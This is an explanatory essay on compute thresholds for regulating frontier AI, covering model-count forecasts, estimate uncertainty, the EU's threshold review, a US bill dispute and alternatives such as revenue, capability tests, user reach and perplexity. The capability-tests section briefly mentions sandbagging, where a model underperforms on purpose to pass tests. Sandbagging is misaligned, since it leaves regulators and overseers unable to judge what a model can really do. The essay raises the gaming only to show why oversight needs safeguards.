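A regulator needs to know how many models it will have to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). In this forecast, each year adds more models than the year before. The paper starts from Epoch AI's set of notable models, simulates many ways future releases could be spread across levels of training compute, and counts the models above each threshold.

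Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar picture and shows what the numbers depend on. Epoch AI first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on the computing cluster, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would compare with the largest much as they have since 2010, with a few close behind and many far smaller. Finally, it estimated how many notable models developers would release each year and drew that many from the pattern. Its three scenarios assume different levels of investment and competition:

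| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 |

In the first years, the count depends mostly on how many models come within a factor of ten of the largest. That matters much less by 2030, because the largest runs are far above 10^26 in every scenario.

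Raising the threshold tenfold would keep it useful for only another year or two. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26, and the number above 10^27 passes 100 by 2030.

The median projection of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by January 2027 now looks too high. Published estimates put at least three models above that level (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra), and Claude Opus 4 is a speculative fourth. Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run would grow by a factor of 4.6 each year, but growth has probably been slower since mid-2025. Leading developers have also published less, which lowers the known count but not the actual number of models.

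The forecast range implies that the number of models above the 10^25 threshold grows by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 a year from the 33 that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025. That seems plausible, but the uncertainty is larger than the range suggests. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) made its own projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and across the three, the intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007.

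Forecasts based on notable models also miss many smaller ones. As of May 2025, at least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number of models could be four times its projection or more. The EU's 10^25 threshold is already almost two orders of magnitude below the frontier.

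### Why some counts say 12 and others over 30

Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, reported in April 2026 that 12 notable models in Epoch AI's database had crossed 10^25 FLOP. Twelve days later, the site put the number at over 30. It suggested that developers had released many new models in between, or that Epoch AI had revised its estimates.

Epoch AI's data suggest a simpler explanation: the two numbers came from different lists. Its separate list of models above 10^25 already had 33 entries in mid-2025, so a sudden jump in spring 2026 isn't needed to explain the difference. That list is deliberately inclusive, and eight of its entries have no compute estimate. Removing every entry labelled "Speculative" and every estimate that relies on benchmark scores alone leaves 16. Only nine have the "High-precision" label. A stricter filter could easily give a count of 12 from the same evidence.

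The true number in mid-2025 could also have been higher than 33, up to 55 if all 22 of the models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out were above the threshold.

The count also depends on which versions are treated as separate models. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 on V3. The mid-2025 list has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, even though OpenAI probably built them on existing models. A regulator that counted every version on the market would get a larger number than either the forecast or the list.

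The legal duty of a systemic-risk model provider depends on how much compute the developer actually used. A change in Epoch AI's database therefore can't make a company such a provider, although Tech Jack Solutions warns that an update to the accounting could.

### Models close to a threshold

An outside estimate can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Take a model with an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a 90% interval of ten times either way, which is Epoch AI's "Likely" label. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so one standard deviation is 1 / 1.645 ≈ 0.61 orders of magnitude. The threshold of 10^26 is 0.52 orders of magnitude above the estimate:

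0.52 / 0.61 ≈ 0.86 standard deviations

The chance of being at least that far above the estimate is about 19%. The chance that the model is really below 10^25 is slightly higher. The table repeats the calculation for Epoch AI's other labels.

| Label for an estimate of 3 × 10^25 | Really below 10^25 | Between the thresholds | Really above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3 times either way) | 5% | 91% | 4% |
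| Likely (10 times) | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Speculative (31 times) | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Developers can estimate training compute much more accurately than outsiders can, because they know what they trained. Erben and colleagues report that counting operations and counting chip time usually give estimates within a factor of two of each other, even when some inputs are guesses. The uncertainty is mainly a problem for a regulator trying to find developers who haven't reported a model.

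Some models are close enough to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for small differences in compute to matter. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that have a compute estimate, nine are above the threshold by less than a factor of two. Inflection AI reported exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. It said that the next version, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just below the threshold. Epoch AI still listed Inflection-2.5 because it assumed that a better model had used at least as much compute as its predecessor.

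### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold can cover ordinary models while missing unusually capable ones. Maldonado calls the burden on ordinary models a compliance tax, because developers have to produce risk frameworks and reports for models that pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk. Capable models can fall below the threshold when developers train more efficiently or derive a small model from a large one, for example by distillation or by pruning, which removes the less useful parameters.

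The threshold of 10^26 FLOP already has both problems. Grok 3 took at least 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 139 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 158 but probably took only 1 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, so the threshold covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one. Lowering it to 10^25 would probably bring in K3, but also dozens of older models. Raising it could exempt Grok 3 but would still miss K3. Because K3 used less compute, no compute threshold can cover it without also covering Grok 3.

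In 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in detail against compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues answer five of her objections, with mixed success.

Her central objection is that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, as small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept this but point out that the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. That is a good answer for the EU, provided the Commission uses the power, but it doesn't help in California, New York or Illinois, whose laws give nobody an equivalent power.

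Hooker also argues that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues propose setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is less arbitrary, but it bases the threshold on how many models a regulator can examine rather than on how dangerous they are.

The reply is stronger on measurement. Hooker complained that the rules don't specify how to treat different number formats and newer model designs. Measuring chip use avoids most of these difficulties because it works for any design. It works less well for combined models. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and merges them into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving a total of 10^25 instead of 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, but say they had seen no evidence of it.

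The remaining two objections are that training compute ignores factors such as data quality, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date. Erben and colleagues would deal with both by adjusting the threshold. Their main recommendation is to raise it, but better data lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. They can defend raising it only if they stop trying to cover a fixed level of capability, which they largely do.

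They also say that compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that takes little compute, because capability would rise while compute stayed the same. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. GPT-5 came fairly close, since it used less compute than GPT-4.5 and was much more capable, but OpenAI has since returned to larger runs.

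### The EU's unfinished review

The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and has been under pressure to do so since at least mid-2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

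In October 2025 the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists their subjects, which include compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

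A threshold of 10^26 may have been too high for Erben and colleagues' own purpose, which was to cover 10 to 20 models. Of the 25 models with an estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 were above it. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered 12. The 10^26 threshold would also have exempted both models from Mistral, the only EU company on the list.

Other critics object to relying on one number at all. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the compute thresholds depart significantly from the Act's original approach of defining AI systems without reference to a particular technology.

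In early 2026, the Commission seemed ready to review the compute threshold. Drawing on an internal note, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review among the year's priorities, but lists work on the criteria for systemic risk as postponed. If those are the criteria for designating smaller models, the delay weakens the best reply to Hooker's central objection.

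Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number by April, and that observers expected tens of models to cross the existing threshold within months. Bertuzzi described the Commission's difficulty as adapting to the technology while keeping the law predictable. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, four months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules.

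### An American dispute over 10^25

A similar argument began in Washington in October 2026. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic wrote the bill. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

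The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers, nearly all of them large companies or very well-funded laboratories, so the known models don't fit Sacks's prediction at present. But falling costs make it more plausible for the future. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 on optimistic assumptions. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year as the year before, the same run will cost about $2 million in 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

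The effect would depend on the bill's other conditions. A revenue test like California's would spare most start-ups the heaviest duties, even with a threshold of 10^25.

### Moving the threshold

The proposed replacements for a fixed threshold differ in when a regulator can apply them and in whether they cover models that are more capable than their compute suggests:

| Trigger | Available before training? | Covers capable models trained with little compute? |
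|---|---|---|
| Compute, with regular updates | Yes | Only if the threshold falls |
| Compute relative to the largest model | Yes, if the largest figure is known | No |
| Training cost | Roughly | No |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | If the developer is large |
| Capability tests | No | Yes |
| Number of users | No | If the model is popular |
| Perplexity | As a prediction | Partly |

The smallest change would be to update the threshold regularly. Under the plan from Erben and colleagues, the regulator would check at each review how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast training is becoming more efficient. The compute used in the largest training runs can double in six months, so the regulator would have to set the threshold for where it expects the frontier to be at the next review. It would also need to publish likely future thresholds, because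 a training run takes two to six months and developers want to know the rules before they start.

Scheduled reviews of a threshold require permanent technical staff and the legal power to change it, which the American states have left with their legislatures. Evidence on efficiency is also hard to get because experiments at the scale of the largest models are too expensive to run. Developers could time a training run around a review, or influence the result by choosing which figures to disclose.

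A relative threshold would update automatically. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest, the number of models covered each year would stay fairly stable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest model, the relative threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the states' fixed threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing, the relative threshold will rise above the fixed one.

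A relative threshold is weak because every developer's duties depend on one company's figure. If Epoch AI revised its compute estimate for the largest model by as much as it revised Grok 3's, the threshold would fall by a quarter. A leading developer could also announce an enormous training run to raise the threshold above its own smaller models, or keep a run secret so that the threshold stayed low for its rivals. Basing the threshold on the trend across several large models, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would make such manipulation harder.

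A relative threshold can have odd effects even when the figure it depends on is reported honestly. When a larger model comes out, the threshold rises, and developers of some existing models no longer have safety duties for them, although the models haven't changed. Developers who train models efficiently also face lighter regulation. Kimi K3, for example, would be even further below the threshold after the next record training run.

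### Looking at the developer instead

A threshold based on training cost would be easier for most people to understand than one based on FLOP, but it would measure nearly the same thing less precisely. It would need adjusting for cheaper chips as well as better methods, and it would need rules on whether to include costs like salaries, experiments and failed runs. A developer could stay below it by recording part of a run as general research, or by training on chips it already owned and assigning them a low value. Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds feasible but see little advantage in them.

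Revenue is a better complement to compute. Accountants already audit it, developers know it before they start training, and a revenue threshold excludes small companies that can't afford a compliance department. California's law also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by putting its models in a separate subsidiary.

But revenue measures a company's ability to bear the cost of regulation, not the risk from its models. A revenue threshold exempts well-funded start-ups with few sales from the heaviest duties, and used alone it would also cover large companies that do nothing risky with AI. Which companies California's law should apply to is still an open question, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting the law into practice.

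### Measuring the model itself

Capability tests directly address the problem of small, capable models. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing body, define frontier models by the dangerous capabilities the laws are about and update the definition regularly.

The main limitation of testing is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Results also depend on how the tester phrases a question and how much help the model gets, so a low score doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Developers can also game the tests by making a model underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, or by submitting a different version from the one they release. Erben and colleagues note that a varied set of tests and fixed procedures would help. A regulator would also need private test questions and access to the released version. That is too much work to do for every model, so compute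 remains useful as a first filter.

The number of users measures a different aspect of risk. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another of the Joint Research Centre studies, which proposes treating a model's "reach" as a key indicator. This suits harms that grow with use, such as a popular chatbot giving millions of people the same bad advice. It is less useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause harm. It would also miss models that a company uses only internally.

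Counting users is also difficult. One model can run inside thousands of other companies' products, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it. A company could keep each model's count low by splitting its users among several slightly different versions, unless the rules grouped those versions together.

The newest proposed measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested using it to set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. AI companies would agree on these limits and raise each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The proposal is about limiting development, not deciding which developers must file reports, but a law could also use perplexity to trigger reporting requirements.

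Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a better pretraining method, as well as when it uses more chips. Developers can also predict it from smaller runs before they commit to a large one. To compare companies, a regulator would need a shared set of unpublished text, a correction for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and access to each model's probabilities.

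Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate, but he criticised perplexity as a basis for limits. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose benefits it doesn't capture. The last point is the most serious, because a limit on perplexity could redirect progress without slowing it.

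Developers could game perplexity scores in either direction. They could improve a score by training on text similar to the test, or stay under a limit by making the model output less confident probabilities. The second method would worsen perplexity without changing which token the model ranked first, so the model would be just as useful. To prevent this, the regulator would have to run the model itself instead of accepting the developer's figure.

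A fixed perplexity threshold would also go out of date. Ivanov's tests of open-weight models showed that newer models are more capable than older ones with the same perplexity. A perplexity threshold might go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but a regulator would still have to keep revising it.
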